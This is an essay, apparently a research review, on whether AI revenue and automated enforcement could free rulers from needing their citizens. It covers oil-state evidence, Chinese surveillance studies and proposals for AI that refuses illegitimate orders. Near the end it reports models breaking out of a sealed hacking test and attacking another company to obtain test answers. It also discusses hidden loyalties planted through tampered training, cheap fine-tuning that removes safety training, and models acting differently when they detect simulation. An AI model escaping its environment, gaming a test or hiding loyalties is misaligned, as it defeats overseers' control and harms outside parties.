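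The finding has limits that matter for AI. It held for left-wing movements but not for the small, mixed group of others, and it disappeared when Eibl and Hertog replaced oil income with income from minerals or foreign aid. That may be because those sums are much smaller, but it is still a reason not to assume that all easy money has the same effect. Rulers also increased repression after the threats began, while they were handing out welfare.

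Drago and Laine cite this research and give three reasons not to rely on the threat of revolt. They argue that the threat leaves the ruler's underlying incentives unchanged, so it doesn't really break the curse. They expect that a regime that has bought off its people could go back to repressing them. And they think AI surveillance and drones would make revolt much less of a threat.

Oman doesn't fit well with the worry that rulers will take the welfare back. Its left-wing movements had almost disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the state was still providing generous services more than four decades later. Eibl and Hertog explain that welfare programmes are hard to withdraw, partly because cutting them gives the opposition an issue to rally around.

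But that protection works only if the ruler still has reason to fear an opposition. Eibl and Hertog also say that rulers choose welfare partly because repression is risky, and that one of the risks is that members of the security forces may defect. Oman's schools may therefore have depended partly on the chance that soldiers would disobey. If machines removed that chance, a ruler would have less reason to build schools like Oman's, and perhaps less reason to keep existing ones. The Omani case therefore gives little support to Drago and Laine's worry about withdrawn welfare unless they are also right about surveillance and drones.

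### Norway and earlier democracy

Norway is Drago and Laine's main example of a country that escaped the curse through good government. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. They stress that Norway already had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and little corruption when it found oil, and that few countries could copy its example. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to break the curse in the age of AI.

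They support this with Masi and Ricciuti (2019), *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, which they summarize as showing that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. But the study covers only 12 developing countries, and Norway is not among them. Its main results are about what happened after discoveries peaked, when a country starts to find less new oil, rather than after the first discovery.

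Masi and Ricciuti compared each country with a weighted mix of similar countries that had not passed such a peak. Six of the 12 ended up significantly less democratic than their comparison, though not always because they moved towards dictatorship. Vietnam's score never changed, and it fell behind only because the comparison countries democratized. The evidence that earlier democracy protects a country comes from India and Colombia, the only two with high scores beforehand. Neither government depends mainly on oil revenue, so these cases are weak evidence about a state that would depend mainly on revenue from AI.

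Norway is also only a partial test, because about 70 percent of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil, its citizens still work and pay taxes, and its police are human. It does count a little against the argument that competition would force states to abandon their citizens, since Norway has saved and spent oil money for its people's benefit without any obvious penalty. But a country can put AI revenue straight into more AI, so it would give up more by saving that money or spending it on its citizens.

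### How AI income would differ from oil income

Oil states rely little on taxpayers but still need soldiers. Andersen and colleagues describe governments that spend heavily to keep the armed forces loyal so that they will silence dissent. The record of oil states is therefore evidence of what happens when a ruler needs less revenue from the population, but not of what happens when a ruler also stops needing enforcers.

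Oil also leaves most other work worth doing. A Venezuelan nurse or builder was still useful after the country found oil, even if the government no longer needed their taxes. Labour-replacing AI would eliminate wages as well as the tax revenue from them. The comparison with oil probably understates the danger here, because people in an oil state can still support themselves and strike.

Another difference makes AI look less dangerous for now. Oil states sell largely to foreign buyers, so their revenue doesn't depend on whether their own citizens can afford anything. AI companies sell to firms that mostly sell to the public, and if wages collapsed, many of those firms would go out of business. Drago and Laine expect this protection to be temporary. They think companies could eventually trade energy, computing power and robots among themselves, and that states and very rich people could provide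 the remaining demand with projects such as colonizing Mars.

The government may not get the money, either. An oilfield can't leave the country, but a multinational AI company can move its profits to a place with lower taxes. Its home government might then lose income tax and gain little in return, and countries with no large AI companies would be worse off still. These governments would be short of money, almost the opposite of a rentier state's position. A government that did live on taxes from a few AI companies would depend on those companies, and their owners, unlike an oilfield, could bargain with it. In selectorate terms, the owners might join the winning coalition.

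Companies with that much leverage could be dangerous in themselves, and Drago and Laine expect AI firms to wield economic power that only states have had. The oil studies offer little evidence about that. But if Andersen and Ross's history is a guide to governments, a government gaining direct control of AI income, as oil states did with oil income in the 1970s, would be a better warning sign than a rising share of company taxes.

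### Remedies and the token tax

Drago and Laine propose three remedies: avert, diffuse and democratize. "Avert" means building defences against AI-assisted disasters, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and rewriting insecure software, so that governments have less excuse to centralize control of AI. "Diffuse" means building AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and in the longer run giving everyone AI that serves them personally. "Democratize" means tying institutions more closely to citizens before AI weakens the incentives to listen to them. They don't think institutional reform would last without the technology from the first two remedies, because the curse would keep undermining it.

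The plan to keep people productive is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If competition forces firms to replace workers as soon as machines are cheaper, it will also discourage firms from using tools designed to keep those workers employed. Such tools could still delay replacement, and might do so for longer where people keep an advantage, such as in work that relies on local knowledge.

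*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a more direct way to replace the lost revenue: a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Providers commonly charge by the token, and the tax would add a percentage to that charge. It would apply to final consumers but not to businesses buying AI as an input. Each country would tax the AI used within its borders, wherever the computers are, which would give some revenue to countries without AI companies of their own. Cloud computing firms would check the token counts, since AI providers could misreport them.

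Irwin and colleagues borrow the comparison with rentier states but overstate it. Their claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child survival. The comparison also raises a problem for the token tax they propose. The tax would keep the government solvent, as oil does in rentier states, but the fear behind the intelligence curse is that a government could be solvent without its people.

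The exemption for businesses helps here, perhaps more than Irwin and colleagues intended. A tax on final consumers raises money only while ordinary people have money to spend, so a government that relied on it would have a reason to keep them from becoming poor. It would lose that reason if it could raise enough by taxing trade between AI companies instead.

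## Replacing or monitoring the people who enforce orders

Oil states can do without most taxpayers, but they still pay soldiers and police to deal with opponents. To see how much of that work AI could take over, suppose a teacher in a provincial city, under an authoritarian government, posts a call to gather in the main square on Sunday. The government has to notice the post, decide what to do about the teacher, arrest her and keep her locked up.

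### From the post to the prison cell

Noticing the post now takes very little human labour. China had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023, too many for human censors to read everything they post. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how platforms such as WeChat and Weibo adopted software that scans text, photos and video in real time and can block a post before it spreads. If the teacher stays offline and turns up on Sunday, cameras may recognize her. The Signal's *The other AI* (2023) cites a Reuters review of more than 2,000 Russian court cases, which found that facial recognition had helped police arrest hundreds of people. The police first used it to find people who had joined demonstrations. After the invasion of Ukraine, they also used it to stop people on their way to demonstrations.

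AI may also lead governments to forbid more. China's Ethnic Unity Law, in force since July 2026, bars parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce a law that broad.

Officials still play a large part in deciding what happens to the teacher. Chinese rules for generative AI require human review of politically sensitive functions. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) also give a technical reason for caution in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. They explain that software is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect, but much worse at picking out dangerous strangers from millions of people.

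Once officials have decided on a punishment, software can sometimes carry it out too. In 2022, when depositors in Henan province wanted to travel to protest about their frozen savings, local officials reportedly turned the depositors' Covid health codes red. The red codes barred them from travelling, so nobody had to arrest them. This is about as close as any government has come to repression without enforcers, but it worked only because people were already checking codes at stations and doorways during the pandemic.

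Arresting the teacher still takes people. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, reports that the Communist Party finds its present system corrupt, costly and labour-intensive, and wants a national command centre in which AI works through drones, autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. No government yet has a robot police force that can work without human officers. Armed drones are common in war, and a ruler could use them against a crowd, but a drone can't search a flat or capture someone alive.

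Prisons could probably manage with fewer guards if they had more cameras and electronic locks, but people still have to search, treat and interrogate prisoners. So repression is easiest to automate when it is very mild, like blocking someone's travel, or very violent, like killing them. A ruler with few reliable police might use both more often and arrest fewer people.

Iran relied on people to carry out violence. After the protests of 2022, the government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but women kept breaking it, and the cameras didn't prevent the uprising of January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign militias. They say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000, far more than activists had confirmed by February.

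### Watching the enforcers

In *The AI Autocrat* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier distinguish two ways AI could ease a dictator's agency problem. They begin with an employee of Russian state television who ran onto the evening news in March 2022 with an anti-war sign. A ruler can use AI to catch such people earlier (monitoring) or to do their jobs (substitution). Even if rulers can't yet do without enforcers, they can watch them more closely.

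Dictators often promote mediocre loyalists because a capable general could also stage a coup, and their states are badly run as a result. A ruler who could detect disloyalty, or who had no human generals, could choose competence with less fear of a coup.

Much of what monitoring would catch is ordinary laziness. The Diplomat (2023) described security guards at Chinese checkpoints who opened bags without looking inside and waved everyone through at rush hour. China also employs large numbers of grid officers, community workers and "stability maintenance information officers" to watch their neighbours. According to the Social Science Research Council, most such agents are not formal government employees and keep their jobs only if they perform well, which gives them a reason to work, or at least to appear to. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through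 Digital Surveillance* (2026) summarizes research by Han Zhang, who calls the emerging system a two-layer panopticon, in which digital tools can track the agents as well as the citizens. Surveillance data doesn't stop a protest unless local agents act on it, and governments used to have little idea whether the agents were really patrolling.

The same tools can also be used to monitor civil servants. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that officials have been able to resist abuses of power partly because politicians couldn't see what those officials thought or did. AI can merge records once kept in separate systems, so a leader can identify and punish supposedly disloyal officials in large numbers. Nagawa draws on both democracies and dictatorships, and wants legal protections for officials that account for this surveillance.

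Officials can resist being monitored, as they did with a Chinese system called Zero Trust. According to Gunitsky's *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the system compared records across more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Those bureaucrats had the leverage to get rid of it because the state still needed them.

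Monitoring is also less useful against a mass refusal than against individual shirkers. In Bangladesh the junior officers told the army chief openly that they didn't want to shoot. With better surveillance, Hasina would have known sooner and might have replaced a few commanders in time. But a ruler needs other officers to punish the disobedient ones, so if most of the army is unwilling, the ruler may know exactly who is disloyal and still have nobody to arrest them.

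### AI workforces with one loyalty

Replacing enforcers with machines would solve that problem if the machines could do the whole job. So far the examples are mostly from broadcasting and office work. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian network RT, has said that some of its anchors are AI-generated, and was pleased that they need no salary and won't get arrested. Gunitsky also cites a Russian minister who thinks AI could replace half of the country's officials, and a plan in the United Arab Emirates to hand half of federal government operations to AI agents within two years. None of these AIs would carry out an arrest, although an AI official could sign the warrant.

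In a report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn of a more extreme possibility, an AI workforce loyal only to its leader. Human staff are usually also loyal to the law, their colleagues or their own consciences. In an army of identical AI copies, if one copy accepts an order, the others very probably will too.

The second danger the report describes is a secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its institution but actually serves whoever tampered with its training. This could help a leader take over a democracy without alarming anyone. It could also ruin a dictator, since the chief engineer of the robot army might be the one who tampered with it.

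### What researchers have measured in China

The most detailed evidence that AI helps a government against protest comes from facial recognition in China. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected 9,267 reports of local unrest there between 2014 and 2020. From almost three million government contracts, they identified 28,023 between security agencies and facial-recognition firms. Local agencies bought more facial recognition after unrest, especially in the following quarter, and more high-resolution cameras to go with it.

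It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later unrest, because places that expect trouble buy more equipment. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but not what the police already own. Weather that usually increases unrest increased it less where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or more modern local governments.

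The study's researchers say they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the technology on unrest (Dizikes, 2023, *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*). Only about a quarter of the events they counted were protests, and the rest were demands and threats reported in the news. They also warn against concluding that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

They found that agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police and shifted their hiring towards skilled desk jobs. This is the closest thing to a measurement of AI replacing enforcers. If the trend continued, there would be fewer officers on the street who could refuse an order, but the desk staff would be harder to replace.

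Better surveillance may also make rulers less generous. Xu Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that a ruler has to placate everybody if he can't tell who his dangerous opponents are. Once he can identify them, he may arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu compared changes in Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance systems at different times, and found that surveillance increased public security spending and arrests of political activists, and reduced the provision of public goods. This fits Drago and Laine's argument well, and it happened while human police were still making all the arrests.

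Repression can also spoil the data that AI learns from. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Eddie Yang trained censorship models on Chinese social media data and found that they were less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. People who are afraid don't write what they think, so the training data contains few examples of real dissent. Accuracy fell most during crises, when people suddenly spoke more openly. More data of the same kind didn't easily fix this, but data from freer countries helped. That last finding matters more now because large language models learn from text from all over the world, including much uncensored argument about dictators.

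Later work pays more attention to the people who have to act on what the software finds. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that AI gives autocrats great powers of surveillance, but that they still need people to carry out coercion, and those people can shirk, disobey or defect.

### False alarms and missed threats

Anastasopoulos and Lian think surveillance has a limit that better technology can't remove. Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold. If it is set high, the police miss real opponents, but lowering it leads them to harass more harmless people, who may become angry enough to protest.

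Dissidents are rare, which makes the choice much worse. In their example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will catch about 9.9 of the ten and wrongly flag 1 percent of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 people. The chance that a flagged person is a real threat is then

9.9 / (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.001,

or one in a thousand. The police can ignore the list or waste their time on it.

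Their claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic is too strong. Suppose a second check, also 99 percent accurate, goes through the 10,000 files. It leaves about 100 innocent people on the list, and a third check like it leaves about one, along with 9.7 of the ten real threats. Real checks would do worse because their errors overlap, so all three may wrongly flag someone with odd but harmless habits. Still, the bottleneck in their account is that human analysts can't review so many alerts, and reading 10,000 files is the sort of work AI can do cheaply.

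Their other two reasons are more convincing. First, people adapt by using code words, leaving their phones at home or wearing masks. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, add that activists can also use AI to organize and expose corruption. Second, local officials distort the data, hiding unrest when their superiors want calm and exaggerating threats when they want vigilance. AI officials might not do this, but people would still have reasons to hide what they think.

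China's Covid policy shows how mistakes can provoke a backlash. Anger at lockdowns and arbitrary red codes led to protests in several cities in November 2022, and on 7 December the government abruptly dropped most of its restrictions. Economic strain also contributed to the reversal.

Capable, obedient robots would by definition remove Lian's last-mile problem. They would also weaken the problem of false alarms, which are dangerous to a ruler mainly because angry people gather in crowds that soldiers may refuse to shoot. A ruler with an obedient robot army could set the threshold for an alarm very low, detain thousands of harmless people and put up with their anger. The only remaining harm to the ruler would be the loss of their work, which matters only while the ruler still needs workers. So the limits on surveillance depend to a large extent on human enforcers.

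### Engineers, suppliers and software

Gunitsky and Schneier's main reason for doubt is that somebody has to run the machines. A ruler can't judge the work of the engineers who build and retrain the machines, and those engineers decide which threats the ruler hears about. They call these engineers digital praetorians, after the Roman guards who came to choose emperors. During the Wagner mutiny of 2023, Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. In a future mutiny, engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could delay the alerts by a few hours.

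Russia already treats its IT workers carefully. When they began leaving in 2022, the government offered them deferments from conscription and subsidized mortgages. Gunitsky points out that a regime can't know which engineers it will need, so it has to keep all of them happy.

AI might take over the engineering too. Gunitsky expects AI systems to need human staff for the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent researcher who thinks they will soon be fully autonomous. The need for human staff is probably the weakest part of the argument, given how much code AI already writes. But a ruler who replaced the engineers with AI would be even less able to tell whether the system was working properly.

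Most autocracies can't build the best models and have to buy or rent them. *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance* (Dergacheva, 2026) describes a growing trade in such systems. Even the Chinese state depends on private firms. *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (2026) describes an industry worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year that censors the internet and floods it with content for party committees, with a precision the state lacks.

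A ruler who rents AI from abroad must also please a foreign government. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the end of the month. A police force that relied on those models would have lost them for more than two weeks. Gunitsky notes that rulers have often hired foreign guards anyway, because foreigners have fewer ties to the local population. A ruler can instead download an openly published model, which nobody can switch off remotely, though it may be less capable and will still need chips and maintenance.

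A robot army could also be hacked. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) report that one of Anthropic's models found exploitable operating-system flaws that thousands of developers had missed. A single flaw might let a hacker disable every robot of the same type at once, or give a rival control of them all, whereas the Bangladeshi army had to be persuaded more or less officer by officer.

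A ruler also can't rely on AI soldiers that pursue his orders by means he never imagined, even if they don't mutiny. In July 2026 OpenAI gave two models a hacking test in a sealed environment. Schneier recounts in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that they broke out and attacked another AI company to get the answers to the test.

### Machines that refuse

Some people hope that AI will refuse the orders that a decent soldier would refuse. Anthropic makes this comparison in its constitution (2026), which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. The company writes that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and it wants Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". Claude should refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

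In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose something closer to a legal duty. They worry about "AI henchmen" that obey their principals and ignore the law, so they argue that developers should design AI agents, especially those that work for governments, to refuse illegal orders.

In some ways a model could be better than a person at refusing orders. It has no family for the police to threaten, and if one copy refuses, thousands of others should refuse as well. But a model may not have enough information to recognize repression. A soldier in Dhaka could see the crowd, while a model that matches faces to names may receive nothing that distinguishes a murder inquiry from a purge. A ruler could also split an operation into tasks that each look harmless.

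The ruler's orders may also be legal. An AI system that faithfully followed Chinese law would help enforce the Ethnic Unity Law. In the teacher's case, the government would only have to ban unauthorized gatherings, as many governments already do.

The most serious weakness is that a ruler who controls a model can retrain it. A ruler learns which human officers will obey only when the order comes, and by then it may be too late. With a model, the ruler can give the order thousands of times in simulation and retrain it until it complies, although a model that recognized the simulation might still behave differently in reality. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should stop helping if someone steals the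 model, but it should not resist retraining, because an AI that resists correction is dangerous in other ways. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says that some specialized ones don't fully fit it.

Trained refusal therefore works best against someone who doesn't yet control the training, such as an elected president who wants to use the army's AI against an opposition party. Even then, a few people would have to refuse to retrain the AI. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, already want AI companies to act against repressive governments that use their models to pursue critics abroad. Forethought's remedies include rules on legitimate uses of AI, technical measures to enforce them, and spreading the power to block a coup among several groups. A president would then need the people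 who guard the training process to cooperate, and they could refuse, whereas an established dictator who trains his own models can choose those people himself.
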